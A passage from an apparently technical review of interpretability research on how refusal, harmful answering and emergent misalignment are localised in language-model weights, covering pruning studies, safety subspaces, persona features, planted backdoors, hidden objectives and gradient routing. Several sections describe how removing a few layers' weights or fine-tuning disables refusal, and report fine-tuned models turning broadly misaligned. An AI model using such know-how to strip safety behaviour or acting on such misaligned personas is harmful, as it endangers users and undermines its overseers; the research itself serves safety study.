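The drop after removing components that matter for harmless tasks is also partly arithmetic. If 40 of the 80 shared weights in the example also matter for harmless tasks, removing them leaves an IoU of 40 / (40 + 200), or 0.17. The ten searches are as consistent as before, but some of the weights they had all found are no longer counted. In Llama-2-7B, removing such weights lowered SNIP's IoU from 0.29 to 0.18. This suggests that many of the weights found repeatedly also serve general functions, which makes sense because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it.

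The choice of prompts seems to matter more than chance variation between samples. Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B. The IoU fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset came from the same collection as most of the others, but by 23.7% when it was the original paper's dataset, whose prompts differ slightly in meaning.

They also tried datasets limited to one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, categories with more similar prompts had more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. The five categories gave only ten pairs to compare, so the weaker correlations could be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, with twelve categories, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.28.

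High overlap would not prove that a method is right. In Eswar and colleagues' comparison, the activity ranking was reproducible but misleading. The overlap study also lacks a test of function. One could remove only the weights that all ten searches found, then only the weights that some of them missed, and see which removal does more to stop the model refusing.

### Different weights with the same effect

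Orgad and colleagues seem to provide a more extreme case. They identified two sets of refusal weights in Llama-3.1-8B, one about 2,600 times as large as the other. The sets overlapped by only 0.02%, although removing either largely stopped the model from refusing.

Orgad and colleagues do not specify what the percentage means, and how surprising the result is depends on that. If it is a Jaccard index (another name for the IoU of two sets), it could not exceed 1/2,600, or about 0.04%, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. In that case, 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. If it is instead a share of the smaller set, only one in 5,000 of that set's weights is also in the larger one.

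It would be oddly low for the larger set to contain only one in 5,000 of the smaller set's members. If the smaller set is about 0.0005% of the model, the larger one is about 1.3%, and it should contain about 1.3% of the smaller set by chance. The figure therefore seems more likely to be a Jaccard index, in which case it is weak evidence that the two methods found different things.

However, removing the two sets has different effects. Qwen2.5-14B originally refused every harmful request in the test. Removing the larger set reduced refusals to 19%, and removing the smaller set reduced them to 4%. But the share of harmful requests that the model labelled as harmful fell from 99% to 18% when the larger set was removed, and only to 63% when the smaller one was. Without the larger set, the model also gave fluent but absurd explanations of harm. It objected to a request about distributing pirated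 software because "pirate software" is ambiguous.

In cases like this, refusal looks more like a process with many necessary steps, which fails if any step is broken, than like several copies of one mechanism. If the sets were redundant, as in an OR gate, the model would still refuse after either one was removed.

Eswar and colleagues installed refusal through largely different rows of weights. This is better evidence for equivalent parts, but it does not show that the unmodified model uses them all.

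Low overlap can therefore have at least three causes, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is spread evenly over many weights | Removing any small set has little effect | Removing some very small sets has a large effect |
| Several parts can each do the job | Removing one part has little effect until the others are gone too | Possible for harmful answers, but a poor fit for refusal |
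| The scores are noisy near the cut-off | The next-ranked weights are also somewhat effective | True for harmful answers |

Most of this evidence fits a set of weights with a fairly stable core and an uncertain edge. That would also explain why Orgad and colleagues describe the overlap between different types of harm as substantial while Li and colleagues call theirs low to moderate. Orgad and colleagues compare two sets at a time and judge the result against the near-zero overlap with a harmless task, while Li and colleagues compare ten sets at once against an ideal of 1. The two groups also looked for different weights. Orgad and colleagues looked for those that support harmful answers, and Li and colleagues for those that support safe behaviour.

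Low overlap can also mislead, because weights can affect a behaviour without ranking among the most important ones for it. Orgad and colleagues compared the weights for writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it, and no two sets had a Jaccard index above 0.033. Yet removing the explanation weights from Qwen2.5-14B raised its harmfulness score from 0.17 to 0.51 in a test that supplied the start of the answer, and removing them from Llama-3.1-8B made its answers about harmful topics largely incoherent.

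### Looking for directions instead of weights

Comparing individual weights may be the wrong test. If safety training changes 1,000 weights by nearly the same amount, two searches that differ slightly could rank completely different weights in their top ten, even though the overall change is almost identical. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, avoided this problem by studying directions of change across whole weight matrices.

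They used five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the values before safety training from the values after it. They then applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions ordered by size. The largest k directions form a candidate "safety subspace". When they fine-tuned the model further, they could divide the new change Δ into two parts:

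part inside the subspace = U × Uᵀ × Δ

part outside the subspace = Δ − U × Uᵀ × Δ

where the columns of U are the k directions.

If the subspace were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should change the model mostly inside it and training on maths problems mostly outside it, but Ponkshe and colleagues found no such difference. For both kinds of training, the share of the change inside the subspace grew with the number of directions, as it did for random directions. Changes inside the subspace affected behaviour more than equally large changes along random directions, but this was true of maths as well as harm. They conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions in general.

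They then trained the models on a mix of four-fifths maths data and one-fifth harmful examples, and removed the part of the resulting change that lay inside the subspace. The models became less harmful but also worse at maths. Removing the top directions reduced maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, for about the same gain in safety. The results were similar when the safety training used only direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. No single layer separated safety from general learning.

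The published figures are a little less symmetrical than this suggests. After the mixed training, keeping half of the directions in Qwen2.5-7B gave these results:

| Directions kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the mixed training) | 74% | 1.30 |
| Largest half | 75% | 1.60 |
| Random half of the same directions | 76% | 1.46 |
| Half from a random matrix | 75% | 1.48 |
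| All | 81% | 1.96 |

The largest directions carried nearly twice as much of the harm as the random ones, but had no advantage in maths. In the smaller Qwen models, they carried more of both than the random ones did. The differences are small, and maths accuracy hardly changed until nearly all the directions were included, so this is at most a hint that the subspace is connected with safety in particular.

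Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how similar the main directions of different kinds of training were. The greatest overlap was between maths and harmful training, although one would expect safety and harmful training to have the most in common because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. Maths and harmful training both started from the same finished model, which might make them look alike. But this cannot fully explain the result, because in models with only safety tuning the greatest overlap was between maths and safety.

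The study's last experiment compared the models' internal activity on maths problems and harmful prompts, and again found broadly shared directions. Two sets of harmful prompts were sometimes less similar to each other than to the maths problems. This is compatible with probes detecting harm with high accuracy, because harmful and harmless prompts can share the hundred directions that account for most of the activity and still differ reliably along another that accounts for very little. Similarly, a few thousand isolated weights would barely affect the main directions of a matrix. The study is therefore good evidence against defences that filter out a few dominant directions, but weak evidence against harmful behaviour depending on a sparse set of weights or a single direction.

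### When later layers make up the difference

Removing a component reliably tests its importance only if the rest of the network behaves as it did before. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that it often doesn't. The study used a DeepMind language model with seven billion parameters and 32 layers, and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person played.

For every layer, they calculated how much its attention block contributed directly to the score of the model's answer. They then replaced the block's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because the change also deprives later layers of information they might need. In most layers it was smaller. The difference came from later blocks:

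compensation = sum over later blocks of (contribution after the removal − contribution before it)

Suppose a block adds 10 to the answer's score. When it is removed, a later attention block adds 4 more than usual, and some late MLP blocks that normally lower the score lower it by 3 less in total. These changes make up for 7 of the 10 lost, so the score falls by only 3.

In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later blocks made up for about 70% of the loss. Usually only a few blocks responded. In one example, removing the attention block in layer 18 greatly increased the contribution of the one in layer 20, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. Earlier researchers had suspected that this backup comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes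 break components by accident and so reward robustness, though they call this conjecture.

Some of the 70% comes from counterweights of the kind that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes, rather than from backup. Here the counterweights are late MLP blocks that suppress the answer less when there is less to suppress. They produced almost all of the response to removals at layer 23. Only the increase in later attention blocks suggests that another part has taken over the removed part's work.

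McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in one model, so their figures may not apply to refusal or harmful answers. If they do, removing one layer at a time would reveal only about a third of what a middle layer contributes, and a behaviour's few strong sources could all look weak. Gradient-based scores might not avoid this problem. The compensation was roughly proportional to the lost contribution, so a gradient calculated through the whole network would include it too.

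Researchers could repeat the measurement for refusal by using Weng and colleagues' refusal evidence in place of the answer's score. They would remove an early block that detects harm and check whether later blocks add more refusal evidence than usual. For harmful answers, the best sign of compensation so far comes from Qwen2.5-14B, where harmfulness fell sharply only when weights were removed from both halves of the network. Each half may have compensated when weights were removed from the other, or each may have been sufficient all along.

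### What comes back after the weights are gone

A model can stop showing a behaviour without losing the parts that produce it. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that DPO bypassed the toxicity a model had learned in pretraining instead of erasing it. Steering the model's internal activity, which changes no weights, brought the toxic text back, so the trained model must still have been able to produce it.

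Long prompts can have a similar effect on a pruned model. Orgad and colleagues varied the number of example harmful answers in the prompt. With up to four examples, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.004 or less. With 16, it scored 0.25, about the same as the unpruned model's 0.22. With 256, it scored 0.24 and the unpruned model 0.43. The pruned Qwen models never scored above 0.05. (Each score is the best of three attempts, which makes all of them somewhat higher.)

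In Llama, the removed weights therefore matter a lot for short prompts, hardly at all for medium-length ones, and moderately for very long ones. No weights changed between these tests, so the rest of the network must be able to produce harmful answers when the prompt contains enough of a pattern to follow. Some of these answers may reuse material from the examples, although only content relevant to the request raises the score.

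According to an automatic classifier, fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, but Orgad and colleagues read the answers and found that the classifier overstated the recovery. Some answers had the headings and numbered steps of a harmful answer but no usable content. When asked for a poem in praise of a wartime genocide, a pruned model wrote one condemning it, and the classifier scored this as more harmful (0.47) than the unpruned model's compliant poem (0.36). The researchers therefore asked another language model to rate how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. The median score for the unpruned models was 9 out of 10, while the pruned models received many more scores between 1 and 4.

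A few dozen examples cannot contain all the details in the restored answers, so the pruned models must have kept most of the relevant knowledge. This is good evidence that the removed weights were not its main store, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge is spread across the network or held in some other small set of weights. The restored answers did not fully regain their quality, perhaps because pruning destroyed some knowledge or because the fine-tuning was too brief to restore full access to it.

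Fine-tuning could rebuild the removed weights unless researchers hold them at zero, so recovery alone does not show that other weights took over. If the ability came back while the removed weights stayed at zero, that would be direct evidence of another route. Quick recovery is not a sign of diffuse storage either. A small connection between stored knowledge and the output would be easy to relearn, so we would expect quick recovery if the knowledge is widespread and the means of using it is localised.

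Freezing weights, rather than removing them, also tests whether other parts can take over, but the results conflict. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing a safety region during fine-tuning preserved safe behaviour, and one, by Wei, Huang and colleagues, in which it did not prevent fine-tuning attacks. Where freezing fails, training must be able to undo refusal by changing weights outside the region.

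When weights linked to emergent misalignment are removed, other weights seem to take over only part of the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues removed a sparse set of these weights, then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The pruned models learned to give the bad advice as readily as unpruned ones, even on the examples used to choose the weights, but they gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects much less often. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

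## How training concentrates or spreads a behaviour

Researchers can see where a behaviour is located by examining a finished model, but to find out why it is there, they compare versions of the model from different stages of training, or change the training and look for differences inside the model. Orgad and colleagues repeated their weight-removal experiment on models from before and after alignment training, the stages that teach a model to refuse harmful requests and prefer safe answers. After alignment training, they could generally remove more of a model's harmful answers for the same loss of general knowledge.

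### Before and after alignment training

For each model, they used the signed pruning score to remove more and more weights, measuring harmfulness and accuracy on TriviaQA each time. If harmful answers and general knowledge depend on the same weights, both measures should fall together. If they depend on different weights, harmfulness can fall while accuracy holds up. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that cost no more than five percentage points of accuracy, in a test that supplied the start of a harmful answer:

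| Model | Pretrained version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.3% | 65.5% |

Llama fits the claim well, but the Qwen models hardly changed. Orgad and colleagues point out that the pretrained Qwen models already refused 40% to 48% of the requests before any pruning, so their pretraining data may have included examples of refusal.

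Mistral's instruction training included no explicit safety training, yet pruning made it much less harmful. Much of that improvement came from refusal, since pruning raised its refusal rate from 40% to 83%. When the researchers disabled refusal, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 12.2%, compared with 82.3% for Llama and over 90% for both Qwen models. Learning to follow instructions is therefore not enough to separate harmful answers from the rest of a model.

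The most detailed evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. This table allows a loss of up to ten points of accuracy:

| Checkpoint | Reduction with refusal intact | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | 82.4% | 38.5% |
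| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

The reduction grows steadily from one stage to the next when refusal is intact, but jumps between supervised fine-tuning and DPO when refusal is disabled. Pruning the supervised checkpoint mostly raised its refusal rate, from 46% to 96%, whereas pruning the DPO checkpoint also damaged its ability to write the harmful answer. The two checkpoints had similar harmfulness scores before pruning with refusal disabled (0.60 and 0.64), so a difference in starting scores does not explain the jump.

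One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, lies in how DPO changes the weights. Each step moves them roughly along

∇ log p(preferred answer) − ∇ log p(rejected answer)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose raising one weight by a small unit increases the log-probability of both answers by 3. The two terms cancel, and DPO leaves the weight alone. If raising another weight adds 3 to the rejected answer and only 1 to the preferred one, the difference is −2, and DPO lowers it. DPO therefore acts mainly on weights that affect harmful and safe answers differently. Supervised fine-tuning only makes good answers more likely, so it has no such contrast to work with.

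Orgad and colleagues say that without a controlled experiment it is hard to distinguish the effect of alignment training from that of further training in general, and that they cannot tell whether DPO in particular is the cause. A suitable control would give the supervised checkpoint the same amount of DPO on preferences unrelated to safety, such as which of two poems is better. If harmful answers became just as separable, safety training would not be the explanation.

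They call the change "mechanistic compression", meaning that harmful answers come to depend on a smaller and more separable set of weights. The results are good evidence that the set becomes more separable, but weaker evidence that it shrinks. Pruning could do less damage to general knowledge because fewer weights support harmful answers, or because the same number of weights no longer supports anything else. Alignment training therefore seems to make harmful answers more specific, in the sense used earlier, but it may or may not make them sparser.

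### Features that narrow training amplifies

Alignment training is long and changes many things at once. Emergent misalignment is easier to study because a short fine-tuning run produces it, and researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with the almost identical model they started from.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using an SAE with 2.1 million features from the model's middle layer. The researchers measured each feature's average activity in both versions on a set of test prompts and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The ten included the toxic persona feature and several features for sarcasm.

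The ten features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a satire feature did produce falsehoods. None of the fine-tuned models had a mix of bad behaviours that matched any single feature. So even within one layer, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* is better evidence for a small group of controlling features than for a single one. It cannot show whether the behaviour is concentrated in particular layers, because the SAE covered only one.

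According to the paper, the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning rewards bad medical advice, and amplifying an unpleasant character makes that advice more likely, along with everything else such a character would say. Vetter and colleagues found a similar pattern in open models, where fine-tuning also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of the features that controlled misalignment, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

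A feature can also change well before the behaviour does. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad in the health advice dataset, and 75% in the code dataset.

### Whether different bad data produce the same change

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a single direction behind emergent misalignment. They subtracted a model's average activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction made an ordinary model misaligned, and removing it made several different misaligned models better behaved. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

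Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the kind of training data. They extracted directions in the same way from two models with 32 billion parameters, and included data in the form of code:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1 | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
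| Olmo-3.1 | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1 | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The fifth row is the most informative because the two datasets have the same content and differ only in format. The earlier agreement may have been so close partly because all the datasets consisted of people asking for advice.

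They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing this model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. This is odd because the two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing the insecure-code direction should have very little effect. That direction may carry something that normally restrains the model. Testing random directions would show how often removing one has an effect this large.

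Li, Dai and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They ran the original model on the training prompts, averaged its activity to get a centre μ, and calculated how far each test prompt's activity x lay from it:

distance = 1 − cos(x, μ)

After fine-tuning, prompts close to the centre got the most harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the centre and harmfulness was −0.73. Averaging the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts removed much of the noise, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. Reporting the layer with the best correlation also makes it look stronger. But the relationship held across many layers, and it means that even "broad" misalignment affects some prompts much more than others.

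### Components that can be found before the misalignment exists

If narrow training amplifies something already in the model, researchers should be able to find it in advance and block it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried this with Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf ran the model twice on the same answers, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in each of four subject areas, and the four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

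Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This seems to show that a few directions carry the whole effect, but the experiment does not separate the broad effect from the narrow one. The same removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, giving bad medical advice, so the model had nothing to generalise from.

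Orgad and colleagues did separate them in the experiment mentioned earlier, where removing certain weights before fine-tuning reduced the broad effect but not the narrow one. They chose the weights by fine-tuning a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice, having it answer another 1,000 prompts from the same area, and scoring the weights on those answers. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, misaligned and about something other than the training subject.

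Answers were scored from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the bad advice. Models that had not been fine-tuned scored at most 0.54, and the pruned and unpruned models differed very little after fine-tuning. In most cases, removing weights chosen using one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another. Between 0.001% and 0.01% of the weights were candidates for removal, depending on the model and dataset. Ordinary abilities mostly survived, though removing the extreme-sports weights from Qwen2.5-14B made it significantly worse at coding.

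The current version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* treats harmful answering and emergent misalignment as distinct, since removing the harmful-answer weights only occasionally affected emergent misalignment. Both behaviours appear to be sparse, but they mostly depend on different weights. The abstract of an earlier version stated that the compression of harmful-answer weights by alignment training "explains emergent misalignment", because fine-tuning that engages those weights in one area would affect all the others.

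Nadaf's results also suggest that the timing of an intervention matters. He tried three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning, and none removed the tendency. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the signal re-formed inside the directions that the edit had cleared. Removing activity during training prevented the optimiser from building on it, whereas the finished model apparently had other ways to recreate it. These results come from one model, so they may not generalise.

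### The same attention heads in three misaligned models

A shared direction does not imply shared components, because different heads or neurons can write to the same direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B that they had fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activity at layer 23 towards the misaligned direction. For each of the three fine-tuned models, they kept the five heads with the largest effect, out of 368 in earlier layers. Three heads were in all three sets. Sets chosen at random would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

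They then gave the five selected heads their original output while the fine-tuned models wrote answers to nine prompts. The figures are the percentage of answers that were both coherent and misaligned:

| Fine-tuned on | No change | Selected heads restored | Random heads from the same layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
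| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five of the 576 heads therefore account for about three quarters of the misalignment in two of the fine-tuned models, but less than half in the medical one. The heads also seem partly interchangeable between models. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the three shared heads' output from one fine-tuned model to another, it restored 59% to 119% of the heads' usual effect on which of two prepared answers the model was more likely to give.

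The researchers trained all three models from the same original with the same random seed, and compared them using answers that the medical model had written. It is not surprising that similar training alters the same heads in identical copies of a network. Restoring the heads in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice made almost no difference to its preferences, which is some evidence that these heads are not just the ones that any medical training would change. The search left out MLP neurons, so it does not show how much of the misalignment goes through them.

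In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it was very sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, for example, 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which other researchers had treated as a sign of misalignment, also did not consistently coincide with the behaviour. A component that changes during fine-tuning may therefore be responding to the length or style of the examples.

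### Behaviours planted on purpose

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of training, but researchers also plant undesirable behaviours deliberately. A backdoor, for instance, makes a model behave normally until the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Planted behaviours are useful for testing methods of localisation because the researchers know what sets the behaviour off and which examples taught it, and they have a copy of the model from before it was planted. A behaviour that developed during pretraining offers no equivalent copy, because earlier versions of the model also lack other things it learned.

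In some cases they even know which weights changed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes work by Turner and colleagues that took fine-tuning down to a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter adds

ΔW = b × aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers, one for the matrix's input and one for its output. In a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, this changes up to 70 million weights, but training sets only 19,000 numbers to do it. Any new behaviour must start in that one matrix.

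Knowing which weights changed gives only partial knowledge of the pathway, because the rest of the network still has to turn that change into behaviour. If the adapter is in layer 10 and a search identifies attention heads in layer 25, the search could be wrong, or it could have correctly found heads that use layer 10's changed output. The location of the changed weights is therefore a good check on where a behaviour is claimed to begin, but a poor check on the whole pathway.

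A planted behaviour is likely to be more compact than a natural one, for several reasons. Training is short and the examples resemble one another, so one small change to the network can be enough. The network also has to detect only a single trigger, whereas harmful requests come in many forms. If the researchers use low-rank adapters, they rule out complicated changes. Similarly, the OpenAI researchers call emergent misalignment a relatively straightforward case, because narrow training should make the misaligned features one of the most prominent differences between the original and fine-tuned models.

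Hidden objectives are harder to locate because an auditor may not know what to look for. Marks and colleagues had teams compete to audit their reward-seeking model, and some teams used SAEs to find its hidden objective and trace it to the training data. But one feature related to that objective was active in every conversation tested. An objective that the model learned gradually and acted on only occasionally could be much harder to find.

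According to Haseeb and Tahir, SafeSeek, a method presented at ICML in 2026, learns masks that pick out the attention heads and neurons involved in planted backdoors and in behaviour learned through safety training. Using the same method on both allows a direct comparison of how compact they are. If backdoors turn out to be much more compact, locating them will be weak evidence that the method can locate ordinary harmful behaviour.

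### Training that puts knowledge in a chosen place

Instead of looking for where training has put something, researchers can decide in advance where it should go. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general way to do this. The developer sets aside part of the network, labels the training examples that contain the material to be isolated, and applies a mask to each update:

change in weight w = −(learning rate) × mask × ∂L/∂w

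For a labelled example, the mask is 1 for weights in the reserved part and 0 elsewhere, so only the reserved part learns from it. After training, the developer deletes that part. One intended use is to remove harmful capabilities from language models without damaging their other capabilities.

The reserved part has to be large enough to hold what it is supposed to learn, and its location should suit how the network tends to organise itself. *Gradient Routing* compares choosing the size and location to designing a network's architecture, which people do largely by intuition and trial and error.

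Material can also leak. The original method blocks the gradient at the neurons' activity, not at each weight. In an MLP block, the final matrix W turns the neurons' activity a into the output y = W × a, and its gradient is

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y) × aᵀ

This does not depend on the gradient at a, so blocking that gradient protects the weights that feed the neurons but not W. Labelled examples can still change W outside the reserved part.

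*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents selective gradient masking, a later version of gradient routing that masks the updates to the weights themselves. It removed the target knowledge, biology in this case, with less damage to other knowledge than the earlier variants caused. Gradient routing also needed roughly five times as much computation as training on loosely filtered data. Its final losses on both biology and other subjects were about the same as those of a model trained on the filtered data after only 20% of its training.

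These methods localise knowledge by design, at least for the labelled examples. This shows that a network can learn with localised knowledge, but not that ordinary training localises it.

Another approach is to make the whole network sparse, without choosing where each behaviour goes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a task cannot spread across thousands of them. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. Deleting a circuit's nodes, a tiny fraction of the total, severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

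*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of a small dense model. However, the sparse models have only some of the ability of ordinary language models, and the tasks were harmless. The 2025 paper also describes training sparse models alongside a dense one, to make the approach useful for existing models. Simple linear maps called "bridges" convert the activity of one model into that of the other, so a circuit found in the sparse model might help to explain the dense one.

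The two kinds of model did the same tasks and predicted text about equally well, even though their circuits differed in size by a factor of 16. Training can therefore make the circuit for a given task much larger or smaller without much effect on what the model can do.

### Spreading safety out

Developers may want safe behaviour, unlike harmful behaviour, to be spread out. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, removing refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusal, and anyone who has a model's weights can change them. A refusal mechanism with many redundant parts would be harder to remove.

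Switching off random attention heads during safety training can encourage redundancy. Suppose a single head produces refusals and training switches off each head 20% of the time. The model then fails to refuse in 20% of the harmful examples, and each failure trains other heads to produce refusals too. Now suppose ten heads each add 1 to a refusal score and the model refuses when the score is at least 4. Refusal fails only when seven or more heads are off, which happens less than once in 1,000 examples. After this kind of training, removing any one head would have no visible effect on refusal.

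It would also make the model harder to study, because a search that removes one head at a time would miss all ten. Redundancy among heads would not necessarily protect the model, because all ten could write to the same direction in the residual stream. Removing that direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, would then block the effect of all ten at once. Robust safety training would have to spread refusal over several directions as well as several components.

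"Spread" can also describe how much of a reply a behaviour covers, rather than how much of the network produces it. In a 2024 paper cited by Orgad and colleagues, Qi and colleagues argue that safety training should reach beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Such training addresses attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer, but the model could implement the resulting behaviour either in a small part of the network or across much of it.

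### Why a result may not carry over to another model

If training affects how localised a behaviour is, two studies can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. For example, a researcher who tested OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning, with refusal disabled, would find harmful answers entangled with general knowledge, while one who tested it after DPO would find them largely separate.

Model size also affects how easily harmful behaviour can be separated from other abilities. Orgad and colleagues compared instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, they could not reduce harmful answers without a similar loss of general knowledge. With 7 billion parameters they could, though the loss was still significant, and harmful behaviour was most separable in the models with 14 and 32 billion. Many interpretability studies use small models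 because they are cheaper to run, and may therefore make harmful behaviour look more diffuse than it is in the models people use. The comparison covers only one model family and stops at 32 billion parameters, probably far below the size of the leading commercial models.

A claim about where a behaviour is located should specify the checkpoint and its training as well as the architecture. Where developers publish intermediate checkpoints, as with OLMo, researchers can repeat a search at each stage and see whether it finds the same components. Most developers release only the finished model, or at most a pretrained version with it. Researchers studying those models can't easily tell whether a compact mechanism reflects how language models generally work or how the developer trained that particular one.
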